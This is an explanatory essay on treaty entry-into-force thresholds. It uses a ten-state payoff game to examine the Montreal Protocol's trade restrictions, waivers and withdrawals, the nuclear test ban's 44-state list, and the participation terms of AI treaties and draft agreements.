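The Montreal Protocol also has a share threshold, but its members penalise countries that stay out by restricting trade with them. Governments adopted it in 1987 to limit two groups of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, foams and aerosols, and halons in fire extinguishers. Industrialised members had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and halve it from July 1998.

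### Eleven states and two-thirds of consumption

Under *Article 16* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. If they met these conditions later, it would enter into force 90 days after they did.

The dates in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) show how close to the deadline this came:

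| By the end of | States that had ratified | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 1988 | 12 | Enough states, too little consumption |
| 15 December 1988 | 16 | Still too little consumption |
| 16 December 1988 | 23 | Both conditions met |
| 31 December 1988 | 29 | In force the next day |
| 31 December 1989 | 49 | |

As with Kyoto, the required number of states was the easier condition to meet. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had all ratified by mid-November, but the ratifiers' combined share of world consumption was still below the required two-thirds. On 16 December the European Community ratified together with seven of its member states. (The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* counted eight.) The newspaper reported that the earlier ratifiers accounted for more than half of world consumption, and a UN official said that the new total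 was "certainly well above two-thirds".

Under a two-thirds threshold, a state can block the treaty alone only if it accounts for more than a third of consumption. But by December, the ten Community members that had not yet ratified could probably have blocked it together. The Community's own ratification did not count in addition to its members', so it could not raise the number of ratifications or cause the same consumption to be counted twice.

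The Protocol contained a second, smaller participation clause for the Community. Its members could share a single consumption limit, cutting more in one country and less in another, but only if all of them and the Community itself joined. Any member state could therefore block this arrangement by not joining, whatever its share of world consumption. All twelve had ratified by 30 December.

The threshold in Article 16 is based on consumption, which the Protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. According to the American negotiator Robert Reinstein, in an oral history published by the diplomatic archive ADST, the United States and the Community had deadlocked over whether the treaty should limit consumption or production. The treaty limited both. Basing the threshold on consumption reduced the Community's weight, because the Community exported about 40 per cent of what it produced.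 If it imported little, its production was about two-thirds larger than its consumption, so under a production threshold it could have blocked the treaty with just over 20 per cent of world consumption, instead of just over 33 per cent.

### Joining after the threshold

The clause can explain ratifications only up to 16 December 1988. Six more states ratified before the end of the year, when the treaty no longer depended on them. Belgium, France and Greece had to consider the Community's joint limit, but Finland, Malta and Switzerland did not. Twenty more states joined in 1989. Participation kept growing over the following decade, mainly among developing countries, and became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action*. In the ten-state game, all of these later ratifications would have been against the joining state's own interest.

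Most of the countries that joined late were never likely to determine whether the treaty took effect. Reinstein told ADST that industrialised countries accounted for 90 per cent of consumption in 1987. Even if every developing country had refused to join, their combined share would have been far below the third of consumption needed to block the treaty. The clause therefore gave them no reason to join, even though negotiators expected their use of the chemicals to grow.

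The simplest explanation for why some of the early members joined is that the benefits of cutting back on ozone-depleting chemicals exceeded the cost. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, and substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap.

According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which cites Sunstein, the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries and were large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. In the terms of the ten-state game, b was larger than c for those states, so they had no incentive to free ride. Consistent with this, the United States ratified in April 1988, before it could know whether the treaty would enter into force, and the Senate's vote was unanimous, according to Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator.

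Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls these starting conditions "unusually favourable" and adds that the companies making the ozone-depleting chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements. But a country that used few CFCs, or hoped to build an industry on them, had less to gain from restraint. Many developing countries also had less to fear from ozone loss, because it was greatest near the poles and the cancer risk was highest for light-skinned people.

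### What the trade restrictions did

Article 4 of the Protocol set out restrictions on trade with non-parties, which would tighten over five years:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| By January 1990 | Members ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties |
| By January 1992 | Members list products that contain the chemicals, and ban imports of them within a year of the list taking effect |
| From January 1993 | Developing-country members may not export the chemicals to non-parties, and any member's exports to them count towards its own consumption |
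| By January 1994 | Members decide whether they can also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, told ADST that its purpose was to show countries such as South Korea that they would not profit by staying out. Refrigerators built with CFC substitutes cost more, so without trade restrictions, a country that kept using CFCs could have undersold the members' manufacturers in their own markets. As the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* points out, a non-party that did not make the chemicals itself would also have had nowhere to buy them once the members phased them out.

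The effect on participation is easy to see in the ten-state game. Suppose that seven ratifications bring the treaty into force, and that its members then stop trading with outsiders. Each pair of states that stops trading loses 2 on each side. A member loses 2 for every outsider, and an outsider loses 2 for every member:

| Other states that ratify | If it ratifies | If it stays out | Difference | Difference without the ban |
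|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | +5 | +11 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | +3 | −7 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | +7 | −7 |
| 9 | 20 | 9 | +11 | −7 |

Ratifying is now never worse than staying out, and once the treaty is in force every outsider wants to join. Participation therefore rises from seven states to all ten, so no state is left to ban from trade, and the total payoff is 200. The states also no longer have to settle which three stay out.

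The ban would not work without the clause. If the ban applied from the first ratification, a state that joined alone would bear the cost of restraint and lose its trade with nine others, for a payoff of −25. A state would gain from joining only if at least seven others had already joined, so nobody would want to go first. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) describes the result as a coordination game about joining, on top of a free-rider problem about the chemicals themselves. The threshold lets states commit without risking a trade war against the rest of the world.

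*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) derives these separate roles for the threshold and the trade restrictions from a model of trade. In the model, a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation if a minimum participation clause coordinates the governments, and in equilibrium no trade is restricted. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise a later model by Barrett in which, as in the table, a country's loss from a ban depends on how many countries are on the other side of it. Once participation passes a tipping point, joining becomes the better choice.

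A trade ban makes the level of the threshold more important. A threshold of four was enough to make a pivotal state ratify when there was no ban. Under a ban, a fourth member would lose 12 in trade to gain 2 from the treaty, and the lowest threshold that a pivotal state would accept rises to six. Participation could still stall at six, because a seventh state would get 5 by joining and 6 by staying out. Seven is the lowest threshold that leads to ten members.

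Montreal's share condition may have helped for the same reason. With two-thirds of 1986 consumption inside the treaty, an outsider stood to lose access to most of the market for the chemicals, while members gave up at most a third of it. If the clause had required only that eleven states ratify, the members could have been the ones cut off from most of the market.

Even with the ban, the treaty may never enter into force, because a state that expects five or fewer others to ratify still gains nothing by ratifying. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a public good creates a coordination game at best.

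### Whether members would carry out the threat

In the example, banning trade with the last outsider leaves each of the nine members 2 worse off. Once that state has refused to join, they would do better to keep trading with it, and if it expects them to, the threat of a ban gives it no reason to join. Barrett argues that Montreal's threat was credible because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. With leakage, members would pay for cuts that achieved little and also lose business. When trading with an outsider harms members more than banning that trade would, imposing the ban is in their own interest.

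Barrett and Reinstein say that members never had to impose the restrictions. This is hard to take literally, because Article 4 required every member to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year, and China, India and South Korea had not joined by the end of 1989. But industrialised countries made almost all of the chemicals, so the first ban probably stopped little trade. The threat to later trade, in products and in supplies from members, would have mattered more.

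The members never adopted the most ambitious restriction, on products made with the chemicals but not containing them. It would have covered electronics, because manufacturers used CFCs to wash computer chips. Experts advised that it was impracticable. This limits what the Protocol shows about trade restrictions in general. A customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but it is much harder to tell from a finished chip whether the factory washed it with them.

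The Protocol also exempted non-parties that members found to be in full compliance with its limits. Reinstein explained to ADST that trade law did not allow discrimination between countries in the same situation. He recalled that only Colombia benefited. The exemption did little to weaken the mechanism, because a state could escape the restrictions only by doing what the treaty required.

### Time and money for developing countries

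A strong enough trade ban can make a state join a treaty that harms it. Suppose one of the ten states gains only 0.5 from each state's restraint, while the others gain 3 as before. If all ten join, it gains 5 but loses 10 from its own restraint, a net loss of 5. If it stays out while the others join, its net loss is 13.5. It therefore joins, although it would have been better off without the treaty.

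From the beginning, the Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay each control by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. Such a country could join, keep its access to trade and supplies, and put off most of the cost. Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Uganda all ratified in 1988.

In the 1987 text, members promised only to "facilitate" aid, and India and China held back from joining because they expected the substitutes to be expensive, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*. In 1990 the members agreed to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund. Rich countries paid into it in shares based on their United Nations dues, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

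Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) explains why the treaty needed both payments and trade restrictions. The payments left developing countries no worse off inside the treaty than they would have been without one, while the trade restrictions made them worse off if they stayed out. In the example, a payment of 10 turns the reluctant state's loss of 5 into a gain of 5. Each of the other nine states pays about 1.1 for restraint that is worth 3 to it.

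Barrett argues that the Fund did not solve the free-rider problem, because each of the nine would still prefer the others to pay. In his view, it mostly moved the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. He argues that payments alone hardly change how much cooperation states can sustain, which Carraro and Siniscalco also found.

### Separating the explanations

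The timing of ratifications helps a little to separate these influences. Most of the twenty states that joined in 1989 were developing countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They joined just before the import ban was due and before governments agreed on the Fund, though some may have expected it. This timing is consistent with the trade threat, particularly for exporters like these three, but equally consistent with the grace period. Ratifications after 1990 are harder to interpret because in that year governments both introduced the Fund and replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, which made the loss of supplies a much more serious threat.

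The Kyoto Protocol had a similar clause but no trade restrictions, and Barrett judges that its clause did little to change behaviour. This contrast supports his view that Montreal's trade restrictions mattered, but the costs of addressing the two problems differ too much for the comparison to show how much the restrictions mattered.

Wagner (2016) developed a more formal test in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*. He models ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership rises over time. Other countries' decisions can speed up or delay a government's ratification. Participation is a strategic complement if membership becomes more attractive as others join, as it does with a trade ban, and a strategic substitute if others' restraint makes a country's own less worthwhile. Wagner uses ratification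 dates to estimate the direction and size of this effect for the Montreal Protocol, and applies the same method to European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

This is the right question to test, because in the ten-state game the gain from joining rises by 4 with each additional member under a ban, but stays at −7 beyond the threshold without one. However, ratification dates alone cannot show what caused an effect. Substitutes may become cheaper as more countries switch to them, which would also make each ratification increase the likelihood of others. Such an effect would also be weak evidence about Article 16, since most countries ratified after the treaty was in force.

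### Delaying the sanctions

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions began on fixed dates, regardless of how many states had joined. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some of the older chemicals and do not harm the ozone layer, but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment sets a low participation threshold for its limits on HFCs and a higher one for its restrictions on trade with non-parties, so those restrictions take effect only once membership is broad.

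Delaying the ban lets a small group begin without cutting itself off from the rest of the market. In the ten-state game, four members could start to restrain themselves and gain 2 each, whereas they would lose 12 each from an immediate ban.

The disadvantage is that free riding returns between the two thresholds. Suppose the obligations take effect at four ratifications and the ban at eight. A fifth, sixth or seventh state loses 7 by joining, just as it would without a ban. The eighth loses 11. If it stays out, it gets 21 and keeps all its trade. If it joins, it gets 14 from the treaty but triggers the ban and loses 4 in trade with the two remaining outsiders, which leaves it with 10.

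Participation can therefore settle at either four or ten. A single threshold of seven, with the ban taking effect at the same time, leads to ten members or to no treaty. Negotiators who doubt they can get seven may prefer the two-step version, because four members are better than none. But they risk stopping at a total payoff of 80 instead of 200.

The two-step version works best when many states would join without the threat of sanctions. That seems to have been true of HFCs. The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019 and had more than 100 ratifications by the end of 2020, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. With that much support, delaying the sanctions does little harm, and the ban is needed only for the states still outside when it begins.

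## What happens when a threshold is missed or members later leave

A minimum participation clause discourages free riding only if states believe the treaty will fail when too few of them ratify. Yet the states that have ratified may not want it to fail. Suppose the ten-state treaty requires all ten to ratify, and one refuses. The other nine get nothing if they enforce the clause, but 17 each if they waive it and go ahead. A state that foresees the waiver does better by refusing, because it gets 27 instead of 20.

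### How far waivers could shrink a treaty

Each of the nine could reason the same way and leave the other eight to go ahead. More states refuse with each row down the table. If the states kept to the clause, each would get 0 in every row.

| States still willing | Each gets by going ahead | The latest state to refuse gets | It would have got by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 20 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 17 |
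| 7 | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

As long as at least four states are willing, they gain by going ahead, and the state that has just refused is better off for it. If only three were willing, they would lose by going ahead and would stop, so the fourth stays in. If waivers are certain, the treaty therefore ends up with four members, the same number as without a clause.

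This reasoning assumes that each state expects its own refusal to be the last. A state that looks further ahead may behave differently. Suppose eight states are still willing. If one refuses and others follow until four are left, the first to refuse gets 12, which is less than the 14 it would get as one of eight, so it stays. A treaty that needs all ten would then shrink to eight members, not four. A treaty that needs seven would still shrink to four, because 12 is more than the 11 that each of the seven gets.

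Most economists who have studied the problem doubt that members would let a treaty fail because it missed its threshold. The IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements* judged that threat not credible in most cases, citing Hoel, Carraro and Siniscalco, and Barrett. If states believe only threats that the others would want to carry out, the only threshold that works in the ten-state game is four, because with any higher threshold, a group one member short would still prefer to go ahead.

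*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* assumes that an agreement below its threshold is void. In law, however, such a treaty is usually just not yet in force. The depositary keeps the ratifications it has received, and a state that refuses this year can ratify ten years later. A refusing state therefore risks delay and uncertainty more than final failure.

Those risks can be enough to deter a state from refusing to join. If a state gets 27 when the others waive the threshold and 0 when they don't, it should refuse to be the tenth member only if it thinks the chance of a waiver is above 74 per cent. The figure is 61 per cent for the last state needed in a treaty of seven, and 42 per cent in a treaty of five. These figures assume that nobody else refuses afterwards. Larger treaties can withstand a higher chance of a waiver because membership is worth more.

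Delay works in the same way. Suppose the treaty's benefits and costs would be spread evenly over twenty years. If the nine needed more than about five years to arrange a waiver, the tenth state would lose more by waiting than it saved by staying out. The slow procedure would be enough to make joining the better choice, so the nine would not have to carry out a threat against their own interests.

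### What stands in the way of a waiver

The procedure's speed depends partly on law. Carlson (2019) examined the options for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has lacked its required ratifications since 1996. Its members can't amend the threshold, because a treaty's amendment procedure has no legal force until the treaty does. They could instead adopt a protocol or resolution declaring that they no longer insist on the missing ratifications. Carlson argues that this would impose nothing on states outside the treaty. If every ratifier then acted as if the treaty were in force, he expects the law would come to reflect that.

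Every ratifier would have to agree to the waiver, because the others could not force a state to accept obligations before the agreed conditions were met. This is easy to achieve in the ten-state game, since each of the nine gets 17 by agreeing and 0 by blocking. It would be harder among the test ban's 179 ratifiers, some of which may care a lot about which states are missing.

Lawyers also disagree about whether states would have to ratify again. Carlson reports that some would say a waiver only brings into force a treaty that parliaments have already approved, while others would say it binds states on different conditions from those they accepted. The second view has some force, because a legislature that agreed to give up nuclear testing together with 43 named states did not necessarily agree to do so while a rival stayed free to test. If legislatures had to vote again, a waiver could take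 years, and some of the willing states might drop out.

Members might also refuse a waiver because the treaty would harm them without the missing state. Suppose the tenth state could exploit the others' restraint to gain a military advantage that left each of them 20 worse off. The nine would then get −3 each by going ahead without it, so their threat to keep to the clause would be credible, and the tenth state would gain 20 by ratifying.

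This condition holds for only some of the states that the test ban treaty names. Carlson thinks it highly unlikely that the ratifiers would go ahead without the United States. But he sees limited value in waiting for Egypt and Iran, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already forbids them to have nuclear weapons. A clause that named only states that meet the condition would be much more credible.

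### Forty-four names

Under Article XIV of the test ban treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors.

Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, explains how the list came about. Governments did not want to give up testing before their potential adversaries did. Many insisted on having the five recognised nuclear powers in the treaty from the start, along with India, Israel and Pakistan. Listing all the states with reactors avoided singling those eight out. The negotiators also had a recent warning. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 ratifications, and for a time it looked as though it might start without the United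 States and Russia, which had by far the most chemical weapons. (Both joined in the end.)

The United States proposed a threshold of 95 per cent of the listed states, but gave way to a group that demanded all of them. The group included China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt. Of these five, only the United Kingdom is now a ratifier. Their demand is consistent with a real fear of being bound alone, but it also shows a weakness in letting doubtful states help set the threshold, because a government that isn't sure it wants a treaty loses little by insisting that everyone else join first.

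President Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, and thirty years later it was still not in force, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted on the anniversary. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, but these include only 35 of the 44. The nine missing ratifications, as listed by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, are:

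| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012. Other states have continued to join. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports a 2026 ratification, but Tonga is not one of the 44, so it did not bring entry into force any closer.

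The clause gives none of the nine a reason to ratify, even though each has a veto, because the treaty would still lack eight ratifications if one of them joined. The same problem arises in the ten-state game with a threshold of ten when two or more states hold out.

It also means that a state can leave without hurting the treaty's prospects. When Russia withdrew its ratification in October 2023, eight of the 44 required ratifications were already missing. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that Russian officials presented the move as a response to the American failure to ratify. The United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, said in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification. In October of that year President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons testing, though it was not clear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament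 chief warned that if one state resumed testing, others could follow, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

Koplow mentions hopes that American ratification would bring in China and perhaps Israel. That would still leave several states with long-standing quarrels of their own. Requiring all 44 listed states to ratify makes entry into force unlikely even when most of them are willing. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be about 1 per cent. At 98 per cent each, it would still be only 41 per cent.

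Short lists of required states have worked much better. The partial test ban of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to enter into force. If each of three states has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all three do is 73 per cent. The negotiators chose not to wait for France and China, which were unlikely to join. Neither has joined since, but the treaty has 125 parties. Koplow points out that the partial test ban would still not be in force under the rule in the 1996 treaty.

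The 1996 treaty makes only weak provision for a failure to enter into force. Its ratifiers can hold conferences to decide by consensus on measures "to accelerate the ratification process". *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén 2025) reports that the fourteenth met in September 2025. Koplow holds that these conferences have no power to change the entry conditions. Carlson thinks the wording might allow a waiver if every ratifier agreed, but the negotiators considered a conference with that power and decided not to create one, which counts against his reading.

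### Starting without the missing states

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, has a more useful fallback. It required ratification by every state in the region, and by outside powers that had territories there or possessed nuclear weapons, but each state could waive these conditions for itself when it ratified or later. The treaty opened for signature in 1967 and entered into force for the first states in 1968. Koplow reports that within eight years it was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states.

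In the ten-state game, no state would use such a right, because a state that waived the conditions for itself would give up 10 to gain 3, however many others had done the same. The Latin American states that did waive them had no nuclear weapons to give up, so the ban probably required little of most of them. The states with more at stake did not bind themselves. Argentina did not ratify, Cuba did not sign, and Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving the conditions. The strict threshold let Brazil and Chile support the ban without being bound by it. Argentina, Brazil and Chile became fully bound in 1994, and Cuba in 2002.

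Koplow proposes adding a similar right to the test ban through a second, shorter treaty, which he calls an implementing agreement. His main precedent is the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, whose deep-sea mining rules governments rewrote through a separate agreement in 1994, before the convention entered into force. This shows that states can alter a treaty after ratifying it but before it enters into force. However, the 1994 agreement changed members' obligations, which gave reluctant states a new reason to join. A right to waive the test ban's list would give the nine missing states no such reason, and could make it easier for them to stay out.

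States can also apply a treaty provisionally, treating all or part of it as legally binding before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Carlson cites the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which operated provisionally for 47 years.

A paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) suggests that the test ban's ratifiers could agree among themselves to apply it provisionally until all 44 had ratified. One legal difficulty is that the "negotiating states", according to Carlson, generally include every state that took part in adopting the treaty, not only those that later ratified it. Provisional application also creates the same incentive problem as a waiver. If nine of the ten states apply the treaty provisionally, the tenth gets 27 by staying out.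 Koplow cites experts who opposed the idea because it could give non-parties cover.

Governments have so far put only part of the test ban into operation, mainly its monitoring network. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and more than 90 per cent of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are now in place. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, soon after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends data to Vienna, according to Chernenko's interview with the commission's head, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. Russia evidently considers the network worth supporting even though it does not want to be a party to the treaty.

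The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and their absence has already mattered in one dispute. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira explain that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that they were too weak for it to establish the cause. If the treaty had been in force, a member could have asked for an inspection. The United States and China are both among the states whose missing ratifications keep it from entering into force.

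Meanwhile, the nuclear powers have kept to voluntary moratoria for decades, with North Korea the last to test. This weakens the clause, because states already have much of what the treaty would bring, and a state that blocks it loses much less than in the ten-state game.

The interim duty in article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat a treaty's purpose, also matters more for a test ban than for most treaties. Under a pollution treaty, most of the burden comes after entry into force. Under a test ban, a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's purpose, so the interim duty covers almost everything the treaty prohibits. A state that ratifies may therefore take on most of the treaty's burden before it enters into force, without the protection from acting alone that the minimum participation clause was supposed to provide.

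It is unclear how long this duty can last, because article 18 releases ratifiers if entry into force is "unduly delayed". Carlson argues that the passage of time alone doesn't make a delay undue, as long as the treaty still serves its purpose. Koplow cites a legal scholar who thinks the long delay has weakened the duty. The second view is becoming harder to dismiss, because thirty years have passed and the number of ratifiers among the 44 has fallen.

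Even when enough states ratify, they may do so too late. The Kyoto Protocol's Doha Amendment set emissions targets for 2013 to 2020, but it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. States that met their targets did so almost entirely before the amendment was binding.

### Years to entry into force

Cases like these suggest that demanding thresholds cause long delays. The pattern across treaties is much less clear, as this selection shows (Koplow gives the dates for the arms control treaties other than the test ban):

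| Treaty | Required for entry into force | Adopted | In force | Years, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, 55% of world emissions | 2015 | 2016 | 1 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states, two-thirds of consumption | 1987 | 1989 | 1 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | All 22 listed states | 1990 | 1992 | 2 |
| High seas treaty | 60 states | 2023 | 2026 | 3 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 20 states | 1980 | 1983 | 3 |
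| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states | 1993 | 1997 | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 1997 | 2005 | 7 |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 states, 35% of tonnage | 2004 | 2017 | 14 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 listed states | 1996 | Not in force | 30 so far |

Two of these treaties required every listed state to ratify. One entered into force in about two years, and the other may never do so. The ballast water treaty had one of the lowest share requirements, but it took far longer to enter into force than the Montreal Protocol, which required almost twice the share.

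Even a neater pattern would be hard to interpret, because negotiators don't set thresholds at random. They may demand more ratifications when a treaty's restraints are burdensome, and burdensome treaties would probably attract members slowly under any rule. Some governments may ask for a high threshold because they are in no hurry. The dates also reflect waiting periods, such as the twelve months between the ballast water treaty meeting its conditions and entering into force.

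Speed is also a poor measure of success. The Chemical Weapons Convention could have started without either of the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, and it would then have looked like a quick success in this table. Comparing when a single treaty would have started under different rules is more informative. With a threshold of 166 or fewer ratifications from any states, the test ban would have entered into force by 2017. Under the American proposal, which required 95 per cent of the listed states, or 42 of the 44, it would still not be in force, because no more than 36 have ever ratified at one time. This comparison assumes that states would have ratified on the same dates under any rule, but some may have ratified early because they knew that the treaty would not bind them for years.

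### When a member leaves

The threat behind the clause becomes weaker still once the treaty is in force. Under article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its terms provide otherwise. In the ten-state game with a threshold of seven, if one of the seven members left, the other six would therefore remain bound, and the departing member would get 18 instead of 11.

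Before entry into force, the willing states have to organise a waiver to save the treaty if one state refuses to join. Afterwards, the treaty continues unless they act to end it. Inertia therefore strengthens the clause before the treaty starts and weakens it afterwards. If members can leave freely, the seven could shrink to four, as they could under repeated waivers. The fourth would stay only if it expected the other three to follow it out, since each of them would lose 1 by staying without it.

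Negotiators can prevent this by writing a continuing minimum into the treaty, so that it ends if participation falls too low. Suppose the ten-state treaty needs seven members to start and ends if membership later falls below seven. If exactly seven join, any one of them would end the treaty by leaving. The other six would still like to carry on, but they would have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty first, and that delay makes leaving less attractive.

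If a treaty ends whenever membership falls below its entry threshold, one change of government could end it for everyone. Setting the minimum for staying in force slightly below the entry threshold reduces this risk but allows some free riding. If the ten-state treaty started with seven members but lasted as long as it had six, one member could leave and receive a payoff of 18, after which any further departure would end the treaty.

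The OECD's Pillar One tax convention has a gap of this kind, since it needs 600 points to start but only 550 to continue. If its members had exactly 600 points, the convention would continue if the United Kingdom (49 points) left but end if France (56 points) did.

Withdrawal rules can also discourage departures. Article IX of the test ban treaty would require a departing member to give six months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The other members could use that time to decide whether to leave too, so a state planning to test could not count on their continued restraint. As with waivers, their decision would depend on whether they were better off staying. Six members of the pollution treaty would each give up 8 by following a seventh out, so the seventh has little reason to fear that they will. But a country whose rival was about to resume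 nuclear testing might well prefer to be free to test.

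## Entry-into-force terms in AI treaties and drafts

People who draft AI agreements have so far paid much more attention to what members must do than to how many states must join first. The first binding treaty on AI needs only five ratifications to enter into force. One published draft of a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development needs two, and another sets no number.

### Five ratifications

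The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention enters into force about three months after ratification by "five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states", according to *The EU, UK and US sign international treaty addressing risks of AI* by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

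Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only ratifier in October, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU counts towards the five ratifications required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

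Fifteen of the 21 signatories are members of the Council of Europe. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could therefore bring the convention into force without the United States, Japan or the United Kingdom. Thirteen of the 15 would have to refuse to ratify to block it, and other Council of Europe members could still sign and take their place. If each remaining signatory had an independent 50 per cent chance of ratifying, the probability that its decision determined whether the convention entered into force would be about 0.6 per cent for a Council of Europe member and less than 0.1 per cent for the United States.

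The clause gives states little reason to join, but free riding is hardly the problem because the convention requires so little of its members. Under article 3 of the text (Council of Europe, 2024), members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The article also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". That last exemption would usually cover a company training a frontier model until it released the model. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including those for most private companies, to limit what the convention achieves.

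If Diallo is right that human rights treaties spread norms better when they take effect early, a low threshold suits the AI convention. But it has not taken effect early. The high seas treaty received 60 ratifications in the two years after it opened for signature, while the AI convention received one in just over two years.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports an explanation for the delay from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that its form is binding but its function is still mostly symbolic. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign. Entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how members carry it out, and that conference might gradually develop common expectations of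 them. The article also gives procedural reasons for the delay, such as parliamentary votes and legal reviews.

If Jimoh is right, being pivotal could make a government less willing to ratify. In the ten-state game, a treaty that never enters into force is worth nothing to anyone. But a government that already gets credit for signing might prefer the convention to stay out of force, and so have a reason not to be the fifth to ratify. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness, since legislatures also take years over treaties that nobody opposes.

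The delay also keeps out states that did not help draft the convention. Under article 31, which a Council of Europe note reproduces, these states can join only by invitation and only after the convention has entered into force. Eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, helped draft it. China did not, so it cannot join yet.

### Any two states

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a far more demanding agreement. Its members would prohibit the civilian and military development and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. This cap is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act puts models in its "systemic risk" category (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

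The treaty would enter into force 60 days after "the second instrument of ratification", whichever two states ratify first. In the ten-state game, a threshold of two achieves nothing, because the second state to ratify would give up 10 to gain 6.

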